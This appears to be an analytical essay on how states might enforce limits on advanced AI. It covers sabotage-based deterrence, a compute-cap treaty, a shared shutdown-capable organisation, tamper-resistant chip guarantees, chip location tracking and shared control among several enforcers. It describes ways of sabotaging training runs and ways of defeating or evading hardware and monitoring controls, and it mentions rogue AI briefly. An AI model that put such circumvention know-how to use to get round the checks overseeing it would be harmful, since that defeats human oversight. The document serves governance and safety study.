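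Even the data on national tyrannies are too thin to show how long one could last. If totalitarian regimes last 40 years on average and are equally likely to fall in any year, the chance that one would last a thousand years is e^−25, or about 1 in 70 billion. But if regimes become more stable with age, each might have an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. By one simple version of that rule, North Korea, at 78 years old, has a 7 per cent chance of lasting another thousand. There have been only a handful of such regimes, none lasting much more than a century, so we can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth. Neither assumption accounts for machines that never age or disobey.

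## Proposals for enforcing limits on AI between states

AI, which might help a government entrench itself, is also a dual-use technology. A model that helps design vaccines may help design pathogens too, and a state with much better AI than its rivals might be able to dominate them. Several writers have therefore proposed ways for states to limit each other's AI, most of which include force as a last resort. No government has formally adopted any of these proposals, so the evidence consists mostly of arguments, comparisons with nuclear weapons and facts about how companies build AI.

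The proposals focus on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly every mental task, and on the computing power needed to create it. Developers train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and measure the computation in arithmetic operations. Training can take thousands of specialised chips running for months. A trained model can run on a few chips, so a state that wants to stop a dangerous model has its best chance before training ends.

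### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that the great powers are already in a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

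A state that races to build superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and impose its will on them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop it, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage its project has little reason to start the race.

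They set out a ladder of responses, from the mildest to the most dangerous.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Espionage** | Reading developers' messages; spying on their devices and offices |
| **Covert sabotage** | Stealing weights; quietly spoiling a training run; making chips fail more often |
| **Open cyberattack** | Attacking a data centre or its power plant; deleting code |
| **Physical attack** | Striking data centres or their power plants |
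| **Wider hostilities** | Attacking many data centres; threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and keep chips away from terrorists and pariah states. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether it complies. If this worked, it would solve the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections can reveal too much, but Hendrycks and colleagues admit the idea is speculative.

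Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) combines deterrence with interception. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage disables the AI project itself, so it could work even against a government that doesn't fear punishment.

### Three weaknesses of the standoff

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them. Seeing enough may be harder, because a data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one answering customers' questions, whereas a nuclear attack is obvious.

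Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival has 50 large data centres and is training a dangerous model in one of them. Its enemies' spies flag a dangerous centre 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag 5 per cent of ordinary ones. On average they would flag 0.9 dangerous centres and 2.45 harmless ones, so almost three quarters of strikes on flagged centres would hit the wrong target. Such errors explain why Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections as well as spies.

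Another weakness is that nobody has defined the act that triggers sabotage. AI improves in steps, each of which may look too small to fight over. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that nobody knows what a system will be able to do before it is trained, or how to measure whether it could set off more dangerous development. Striking too early therefore means acting on a guess, but waiting too long may mean the strike achieves nothing, because the weights of the leading freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If training takes 90 days and confirming its purpose takes 60, leaders have a month to go through every stage of escalation.

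Escalation is the most serious danger. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that MAIM works only if every important government already believes in it, and there may always be one that doesn't. They also expect companies and governments to protect large AI projects much better, perhaps with AI that finds and fixes security flaws. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missile strikes would be left, and a government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model in a particular building might risk nuclear war by attacking it.

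MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, which became stable when each side could strike back after a surprise attack. MAIM calls for states to leave their AI projects vulnerable, so a government might disable its rival's project and finish its own before the rival recovers. This is what Jervis calls the doubly dangerous case, in which attack has the advantage and peaceful projects look like threatening ones. MAIM avoids this case only if the victim can still sabotage the attacker's project.

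Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence outright. They accept that an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is larger. Deterrence might give researchers more time to work on controlling AI. But they expect it to work only temporarily, because better methods and chips will eventually let developers do without the big data centres that rivals can target.

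### A treaty with a ceiling on training

Other writers propose that states agree on a limit in advance. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium, which borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Some proposals would allow the largest models only in an international laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that one such proposal would limit everyone else to 10^23 operations and another to 10^24.

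The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

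This is a strict limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times as many as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to house their chips in a monitored facility.

By a rough calculation, 16 H100s that each perform 10^15 operations a second and are busy half the time would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. Someone with a permitted cluster could therefore do a little unapproved training in secret, but breaking the main ban would take years.

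The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Intelligence agencies, police and inspectors would search for existing chips using sales records, power consumption data and reports from whistleblowers. The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, since better methods could otherwise make up for fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them.

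Protective actions against a violator would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Barnett, who works at the same institute, says that extreme cases might require military force. The restrictions would end once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and the world had strong safeguards against misuse. Scher and colleagues accept that this could take decades.

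They also concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but answer that without a treaty, control over superintelligence would probably fall to one to ten people at a private company. That is a fair reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but not to those who doubt it. In the meantime, two states would have a privileged position that might be as hard to remove as the Security Council's veto. The proposed council would also have trouble acting against either of its founders, so each would have to rely on its own spies and weapons to stop the other from cheating.

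### A shared organisation that its members can switch off

A plan published in 2026 aims to give many states the means to stop an AI project. An international organisation would gather most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few supervised sites, develop safe models there and let member states use them for approved purposes. The plan follows the example of the European Coal and Steel Community, which in 1952 put the coal and steel industries of former enemies under a joint authority.

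The organisation would punish violations by cutting off access, first to its best models, then to all advanced models and finally to computing power in general. Members could also vote to switch off data centres remotely. The suggested threshold is around 30 per cent, though it could be higher. At 30 per cent, six of 20 members could stop a project, and a violator would need 14 allies to block them. But six members could also stop a legitimate project they disliked. As a last resort, any state could attack a data centre on its own, even one run by the organisation. The sites would be in remote places to limit deaths.

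This would protect members from the organisation itself, since it could not stop them from bombing its computers if a tyrant took control of it. The protection is uneven because only a few military powers could carry out such a strike, and most members would have only their votes. It might also weaken if the organisation's own AI learned to defend the sites.

| | MAIM | Draft treaty | Shared organisation |
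|---|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | A bid for dominance through AI, with no fixed line | Training above 10^24 operations, unapproved training above 10^22, banned research or hidden chips | Advanced AI work outside supervised sites, dangerous use or refusal of inspections |
| **Who detects it** | Rivals' spies and perhaps inspectors | Coalition inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | The organisation and each member |
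| **Sanctions** | Sabotage, then physical attack | Diplomacy, economic sanctions, then disruption | Loss of access, remote shutdown, then physical attack |
| **Who may order force** | Any rival | Coalition members | Any member able to strike |
| **How it ends** | States replace it with verified agreements | States agree that they can develop superintelligence safely | No fixed end; members regain computing power as trust grows |

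### Drexler's pressure for agreement

Rivals would still have to accept such an arrangement. Drexler, whose earlier work suggested active shields, addresses this problem in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025). He imagines two great powers with advanced AI. Each can seek security through defence, which he calls cooperation, or try to dominate the other.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
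| **A cooperates** | 95 for each | −100 for A, 100 for B |
| **A seeks domination** | 100 for A, −100 for B | Unknown, perhaps anywhere from −100 to 100 for each |

Drexler values conquest only five points above cooperation because he expects AI to create so much wealth that states would gain little by taking someone else's. In his view, states choose the arms race mainly because they think defence cannot give them lasting security. Military institutions are organised around winning, and each side fears that the other would exploit any concession.

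Even so, a state that cares only about these payoffs does better by seeking domination if it expects its rival to cooperate. Good verification can make up for most of the trust that the two sides lack. Suppose, for illustration, that an arms race is worth 0 on average, and that a state that detects a bid for domination in time can turn it into an arms race. Cooperation is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will cooperate is greater than 100/95 times the chance that a bid would go undetected. If verification catches 90 per cent of bids, a state needs to put the chance of cooperation at only about 11 per cent. If it catches 20 per cent, the figure is about 84 per cent.

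Drexler also assumes that defence can win. He considers it a truism that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", and gives the example of AI that monitors DNA synthesis everywhere to prevent an engineered pandemic, though he concedes that monitoring on such a scale suggests "dystopian prospects". Scher and colleagues, by contrast, expect at least one new technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. Even where defence would eventually win, they argue, attackers may act before the defences are ready.

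He recommends bringing a reluctant rival to an agreement with warnings rather than threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. A warning describes what a government would do anyway in its own interest, such as defending its homeland against an attack. A threat is a promise to do something that would also harm the government making it, such as starting a nuclear war over an ally, if the other side refuses. Warnings are easier to believe and less provocative. A government could warn its rival that an AI arms race might destroy them both, and that it would have to arm if the rival rejected a safer option.

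Whether an agreement reached in this way is voluntary depends on where the danger comes from. If one state convinces another that both could lose control of their AI, the second can still freely refuse. But a state that says it will build more weapons is partly the source of the danger it warns about, and it could decide not to build them. Its rival then faces a new threat if it refuses. Drexler's distinction explains why this pressure is believable, but it doesn't make the agreement voluntary.

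The 2026 plan goes much further. It would have European states, led by France and Britain, announce deliberately vague thresholds beyond which they might intervene against AI projects, even those of allies. Interventions would range from trade restrictions to missile strikes on data centres. The plan calls this a warning, but by Schelling's test it is closer to a threat, since bombing an American data centre would be enormously damaging to France and Washington would have good reason to doubt that France would do it. An agreement signed to avoid a missile strike isn't voluntary, even if it leaves both sides better off. Kant might still defend the coercion as hindering a hindrance to freedom, but only if the project really endangered others. The plan's author is also unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

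### Whether anyone could see a violation

These proposals all assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power in places that others can find. Better methods weaken that assumption because they let developers train an equally capable model with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress. They worry that another such jump could come with little warning, and that different approaches to AI might need far less computing power.

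A limit on training can also miss improvements made afterwards, because a finished model can become more capable without new training if it works for longer on each problem, as "reasoning" models do. If that made a permitted model dangerous, inspectors might also have to monitor how people use models. Barnett notes that making a model dangerous this way might take a large cluster of chips, which inspectors would already be watching.

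Outsiders often can't tell how much computing power a model took. Scher and colleagues have confident estimates for only some of the best-known models, because too little of the data is public. These gaps could lead an enforcer to raise false alarms or miss violations. Intelligence agencies can use secret information, so their estimates may be better, but outsiders don't know by how much.

A fixed limit on computing power also becomes less effective as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The next table applies three rates in that range to a model that takes 10^26 operations today. It assumes the trend continues, which the draft treaty's research ban is meant to prevent.

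| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Time until training takes 10^24 operations | Time until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| **3 times** | 4.2 years | 5.4 years |
| **10 times** | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
| **60 times** | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

If a government adopted the treaty without the research ban, the ceiling would stop blocking models as capable as this one after about four years at the slowest rate and little more than one at the fastest. Developers might also spread a training run across many small clusters, each legal. Inspectors could respond by lowering the limits, but they would then have to watch more people, and a limit low enough to cover home computers would need surveillance much like what Bostrom describes. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

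Computing power still matters. According to Barnett, training one of the most capable models may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. A state that controlled the large data centres could therefore slow the whole field, even if it couldn't tell which training run was dangerous. This favours broad, crude measures over the precise strikes in MAIM.

### When the law allows force

The UN Charter bans the use of force against another state and the threat of it. Just Security, a website on law and national security, notes that the International Court of Justice has held that this applies to all weapons. The court has also said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. This is a problem for MAIM, because a government that announces it will bomb a rival's data centre may be breaking the law just by making the threat.

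One of the Charter's two main exceptions is self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack, and they usually cite a test from an American letter about the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. Under that test, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might give a rival an advantage next year would not meet that test. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone could argue for a looser test, but a rule that allowed force against a distant danger would also excuse attacks on almost any rising power.

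The other exception is authorisation by the Security Council. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto a resolution, so the Council could authorise force only against another country's project. A new treaty would not solve this, because it would not bind states that never joined, and the Charter takes priority over other treaties when they conflict. Treaty members might consent in advance to attacks on their own data centres, but lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still be valid after a government withdrew it.

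The lower steps of the MAIM ladder are legally less clear. International law has no general ban on spying. Many governments treat a cyberattack as force if it does as much damage as a bomb, but secretly spoiling a training run might not meet that standard. A state may respond to an unlawful act with measures that would otherwise be illegal, as long as they don't involve force. But building a powerful AI system breaks no general rule today. A treaty's most useful legal effect might therefore be to justify sanctions and other peaceful responses against members that broke their promise not to build one.

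Lawyers took up the question in 2026. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) responds to warnings from the heads of technology companies by calling for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, on the blog Future of Citizenship, discusses how international law applies to the use of force to stop AI that has gone rogue. A rogue system may act for no government but still run on computers in a state's territory. The United States has claimed that it may use force in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with an armed group there, as it did against Islamic State in Syria, but many states reject that doctrine.

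Russia and Ukraine have already attacked data centres, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions these strikes raise. In an existing war, the legality of a strike depends on whether the building contributes to military action and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. A data centre may serve an army and a hospital at once. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) adds that where governments put data centres in peacetime may determine how much danger civilians face later, which supports the advice to build them away from cities. None of this makes it lawful to start a war over AI, though the law may not prevent one, as the attacks on Iran showed.

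### Where governments stand

No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system a state may build. In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose a global institution for AI, according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog that advocates a body like the IAEA. Two months later, a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

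The UN has mostly created forums for discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and restricted both to non-military uses. Discussions in 2026 added a forum on military uses, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes as a crossroads for cooperation between states. These bodies have no inspectors and can't order sanctions. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side can check whether the other complies.

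Scher and colleagues acknowledged in late 2025 that the political will for their proposed treaty didn't exist. They suggested starting by exchanging information and adding restrictions in stages. Barnett finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those inspectors counted missiles, which are easier to recognise than a forbidden training run.

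### Cooperate, race or act before it is too late

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the fullest case that cooperation serves a state's own interest better than racing. They begin with the racers' view that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, then change the payoffs one argument at a time. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Argument added | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
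|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The racers' view** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Racing is more dangerous than it looks** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **The winner may not dominate** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Cooperation brings benefits of its own** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The danger comes from haste, which leaves less time for people to learn to control each generation of AI and for laws and institutions to adapt. The winner might not dominate, because rivals could steal its model, sabotage its data centres or stay close enough behind to defend themselves. Cooperation allows joint research on safety and lowers the risk of war.

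The case for cooperation depends most on the last step, that states can make agreements that deliver real benefits, and this step has the least evidence. In the third row, a state that races never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if its rival races, so the first two arguments alone don't make restraint the safer choice. In the fourth row, restraint is best if the rival is likely enough to show it too, which means a probability above one in three if the numbers are taken literally. Drexler, who also favours cooperation, still ranks conquest slightly above it.

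Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also prefer cooperation to deterrence, because agreed inspections are less likely than sabotage to start a war. Yet they accept that enforcement would have to be very strong, and their only concrete example is severe economic sanctions. Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued that states will break any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force. The two approaches may complement each other. A treaty could set the limit and let inspectors check compliance, which would remove much of the guesswork from MAIM, and the fear of sabotage could give governments a reason to sign.

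Barnett argues that governments may soon lose the option of restraining AI. He identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder, among them chip smuggling, new training methods, the political influence of AI companies and a war between the United States and China. He considers some reversible, such as a government's refusal to accept inspections, and others almost impossible to undo. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove that every copy is gone, and enforcers would have to watch everyone with enough chips to run it. Barnett also counts as dangerous any model that could substantially help to build a harmful one. Since AI companies are racing to automate their own research, controlling only training, which is easier, could stop being enough well before a model is directly harmful.

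Barnett doesn't give a date for the point of no return, and he argues that there may be no clear sign when it has passed. That supports acting early, but it also means that nobody can tell whether it is close or already past. The fast progress in methods suggests that time is short, but most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the most advanced chips. He therefore recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and sharing information between governments now, without yet limiting what anyone may train.

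## Designs that divide and limit the enforcer's power

Whoever tracks computer chips and shares intelligence gains power by doing so. Some designers accept that cheap means of mass harm may call for a strong enforcer, and try to build one that no single person or state could use for other purposes. They divide its force among several parties, or limit what it can learn and when it can act.

### Active shields that watch each other

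The most ambitious design of this kind is the "multipolar active shield" in *Gaming the Future*. Foresight Institute compares an active shield to white blood cells because its sensors and machines would find and stop attacks. In a multipolar version, several parties, such as states, would each run part of the shield.

Sensors in laboratories and other sensitive places would encrypt the data they collect so that nobody could read it. Software would check the data against triggers that all the parties had agreed on, such as the assembly of a known pathogen, and reveal information only if it found a match. Machines would then intervene to prevent an attack. Each party's machines would also monitor everyone else's, and if one party used force outside the rules, the others would jointly shut down its part of the system. Foresight Institute calls this a "mutually suspicious" system because it doesn't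 depend on any one part following the rules.

The parties would publish the designs, test them together and switch on their parts at the same time. The United States set a precedent for sharing such designs when it offered other nuclear powers its inventions for preventing unauthorised launches. The chapter's closest model is a blockchain such as Ethereum, where many computers hold the same ledger and reject entries that break the rules. But a computer can check a ledger entry by arithmetic, while the owners of a shield would have to agree on what had happened inside a building and then impose their decision by force.

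Whether they could win depends on how force is distributed. If five parties are equally strong, four can overpower one and three can overpower two, but three who collude control the shield. If one party is stronger than all the rest together, the others cannot restrain it. The Foresight Institute concedes that the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power before force was balanced enough.

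The chapter also acknowledges the "oracle problem", which is that software relies entirely on what its sensors report. Someone who fed a sensor false data could hide an attack, or get the shield to raid an innocent laboratory. Another problem is that leaks are hard to catch. A party could read data that it should have kept sealed without anyone seeing, whereas a drone strike is visible to everyone. Checking for such leaks would mean looking inside a system built to hide its contents.

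Switching the shield on could start a war. A party that finished its part early would have a military advantage, so its rivals might attack first out of fear. The paper offers "no simple answer to this problem" and also acknowledges a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". It argues for trying anyway because governments will automate surveillance and enforcement regardless, and would otherwise do so with no internal controls.

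That argument is weaker if the project stops halfway. Cameras and armed drones already exist, but encrypted monitoring that rivals can trust does not, so a government that began building a shield could end up with the weapons but not the safeguards. The chapter's most modest proposal, which avoids this danger, is to put a recorder on every machine able to kill and publish the footage after a delay, perhaps 20 years at first.

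### Revealing only the agreed fact

The encrypted sensors rely on structured transparency, which means arranging an inspection so that the inspector learns only an agreed fact. In an example Foresight Institute borrows from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, a guard who opens a suitcase to look for explosives also sees the owner's letters and medicines, while a bomb-sniffing dog reacts only to explosives. Inspections that precise would remove the obstacle to arms control that Coe and Vaynman identified.

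Cryptographers have developed several tools that could help, including the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For example, the owner of a red ball and a green ball can prove to a colour-blind inspector that they differ, even though they look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and the owner says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. If she is right every time, the inspector can be almost sure that the balls differ, without learning which is red. In principle, a laboratory could use a mathematical version to prove that none of the DNA sequences in its encrypted records is on a list of banned ones.

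Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data secret. Suppose three laboratories want to know how many samples of a dangerous virus they hold in total. Each laboratory splits its number into three random shares that add up to that number, keeps one share and gives one to each of the other two laboratories.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
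|---|---|---|---|
| **A's 12 samples** | 50 | −61 | 23 |
| **B's 7 samples** | −20 | 31 | −4 |
| **C's 30 samples** | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| **Sum each laboratory announces** | 44 | −21 | 26 |

The announced sums add up to 49, the right total, and nobody has had to reveal their own number. (Real systems draw the shares from a very large range, so that they give nothing away.)

These tools don't solve the oracle problem, because the arithmetic would work just as well if laboratory C were lying about its 30 samples. They don't prevent false alarms either. The detector in the earlier illustration, which wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people, would still expose about 8 million of them, though it would leave everyone else's data sealed.

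Control over the triggers matters at least as much as the encryption. A handler can retrain a dog to smell drugs without travellers noticing. Cost is a further obstacle to inspecting AI. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple note that zero-knowledge proofs could in theory verify some claims about AI without new hardware, but call them "egregiously expensive" for that purpose.

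### The prototype that the NSA dropped

The NSA had a chance to use a system like this before it built the surveillance programmes that Snowden exposed. William Binney, then a senior NSA official, worked on a prototype called ThinThread, which encrypted data about individuals and would decrypt it only if a judge found probable cause to connect the target with a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread and, according to Foresight Institute, eventually replaced it with a system that lacked its filtering and encryption.

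That account takes Binney's side. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, has said that ThinThread couldn't handle the volume of data. Even if he was right, that wouldn't explain why the agency left the privacy protections out of what came next. Because the work was secret, nobody outside could insist on them.

ThinThread might also have protected people less than its design suggests. A judge's order would have unlocked its encryption, and the judges would presumably have come from the secret surveillance court, which approved nearly all the government's requests.

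### Guarantees built into AI chips

Structured transparency is more promising for AI chips than for laboratories, because the sensor can sit next to what it measures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design called flexHEG, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder.

Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in or out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. The design would be public so rival states could search it for hidden flaws.

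Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations and a company trains a model on 5,000 chips. Each chip's guarantee processor would count the chip's operations and sign the count with its key. Together, the processors could issue a signed statement that the total was below 10^24, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. They could also confirm roughly where the chips are, or that the model had taken a particular safety test.

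No such processor can detect whether someone using a model to find security flaws in software plans to fix them or exploit them, because the model does the same calculations either way. Petrie and colleagues accept that the chips can distinguish good uses from bad only where the computation itself differs, which is the usual difficulty with dual-use technology.

### Reporting a violation or refusing to run it

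The same hardware can be used for verification alone or for enforcement. With verification alone, the chip runs whatever its owner wants and provides evidence about it. If the owner can't produce a statement showing no violations, other states notice and decide what to do. With enforcement, the chip blocks forbidden jobs or stops working when its licence expires. Only enforcement works against a terrorist who doesn't care about punishment, so it is a form of interception.

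Verification alone can add to a government's coercive power, though Petrie and colleagues argue that it gives governments none they don't already have. A government that knows exactly where its rivals' chips are can better target the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. An owner may be free to refuse a request for verification, but under a treaty, refusing would make the owner look guilty.

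*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a bigger risk with enforcement on the chip. A state that found a way round the restrictions on its own chips could veto any change to the rules and leave everyone else bound by them. With verification alone, the others could drop their own restraint as soon as they caught that state cheating. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, even though they are easier to leave.

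They support this with a simple model in which two rival blocs would both keep an agreement if each values winning an AI race at no more than about 1.5 times the present balance of power, whoever breaks the agreement first has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, and the race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A simplified version gives nearly the same answer. If the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, then breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before counting the risk of catastrophe. An 11 per cent risk brings that down to about 1, so leaders who put the risk at only 2 per cent would break the agreement.

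### How states would change the rules together

States would have to update any rules on the chips as AI changed. Under Aarne and Petrie's basic proposal, a chip would accept new rules only if every member of a small group of major states or blocs had signed them with a secret key. No government could use the system against its rivals or its own critics without the others' consent. But the rules could never be stricter than the most lenient member wanted.

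Voting would be faster. If changing the rules took 67 of 100 votes, a state would need 34 votes to block a change alone. Large states would probably demand that many, because otherwise the majority could slow down the chips or models that one of them relied on.

Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version. But if a chip locked itself when its rules expired, any state could shut down AI everywhere by refusing to sign new ones. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some of the states extend the old rules.

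The number of signatures needed for an extension is hard to choose. If one is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If two of the three states must sign, any two can refuse until the third gives in to their demands.

A chip whose rules had expired could also fall back on a permanent minimum that allows small computations. Aarne and Petrie compare this minimum to a bill of rights.

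### What nobody has built yet

As of 2026, the full system is only a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Those that could work now include cloud companies' records, export controls and visits by inspectors. Those that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as tamper-resistant counting of operations and off-switches on the chip, still require research. Nobody has built a prototype for joint control over the start of a training run. The guarantee processor would also be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow down the AI chip.

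Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the firms started at the end of 2026, the system would be in place between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. By the earlier calculation, a fixed limit on training could become too high to block models as capable as today's best within one to four years.

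Secure manufacturing is also a problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices to look for tampering. This would find at least one of 1,000 corrupted devices about 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). The test is useful against secret training of a large model, which would take many corrupted chips. But a thief might need only one corrupted device to steal a model, and the test would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time.

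Checking where chips are is much closer to practical use. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Smugglers can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

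The United States may soon require something of this kind. In November 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect whether exported chips had been diverted. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The chip industry's association had called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told one of the bill's sponsors that tracking was feasible, though never in writing.

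The bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, which could settle for periodic audits. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the chips out beforehand.

Chips outside the system are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that states could monitor new chips, because so few factories make them, and could control the chips in supervised buildings. Efforts to find chips already hidden would fail first as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips. The research group Epoch AI searched public sources for large data centres and found sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million chips to a company, but ownership records may not show where the chips are.

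Satellites reliably detect sites with about 10,000 or more H100 chips, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 chips.

### Five enforcers instead of one

Dividing power helps most when the holders fail independently. Suppose, as an invented example, that a single enforcer has a 10 per cent chance of capture, meaning that someone takes control of it for their own ends. Now replace it with five enforcers, each with the same 10 per cent chance, and require three of them to approve any use of force. A captor then needs at least three, and the chance of that is

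10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent.

That is less than a tenth of the original risk, but the reduction depends heavily on the enforcers being independent. If all five use the same software, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it contains a flaw that lets someone take over all of them, the total risk is about 5.8 per cent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086), and most of the benefit is lost. Adding more enforcers with the same software would barely help, because the risk can't fall below 5 per cent.

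This is an argument against the single open design that both active shields and flexHEG rely on. Public scrutiny makes a flaw less likely, but any flaw that remains is in everybody's equipment. Aarne and Petrie offer an alternative for states that can't trust a common design. Each of two blocs would make its own guarantee processor, every message would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Exploiting a hidden weakness in one processor would not be enough to break the rules.

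Requiring more approvals also makes the enforcers more likely to fail to act when they should. Suppose each of the five also has a 10 per cent chance of withholding approval from a justified action, through error, absence or self-interest.

| Approvals required, out of five | Chance that captors can use force | Chance that a justified action fails |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 41% | 0.001% |
| **2** | 8.1% | 0.05% |
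| **3** | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| **4** | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| **5** | 0.001% | 41% |

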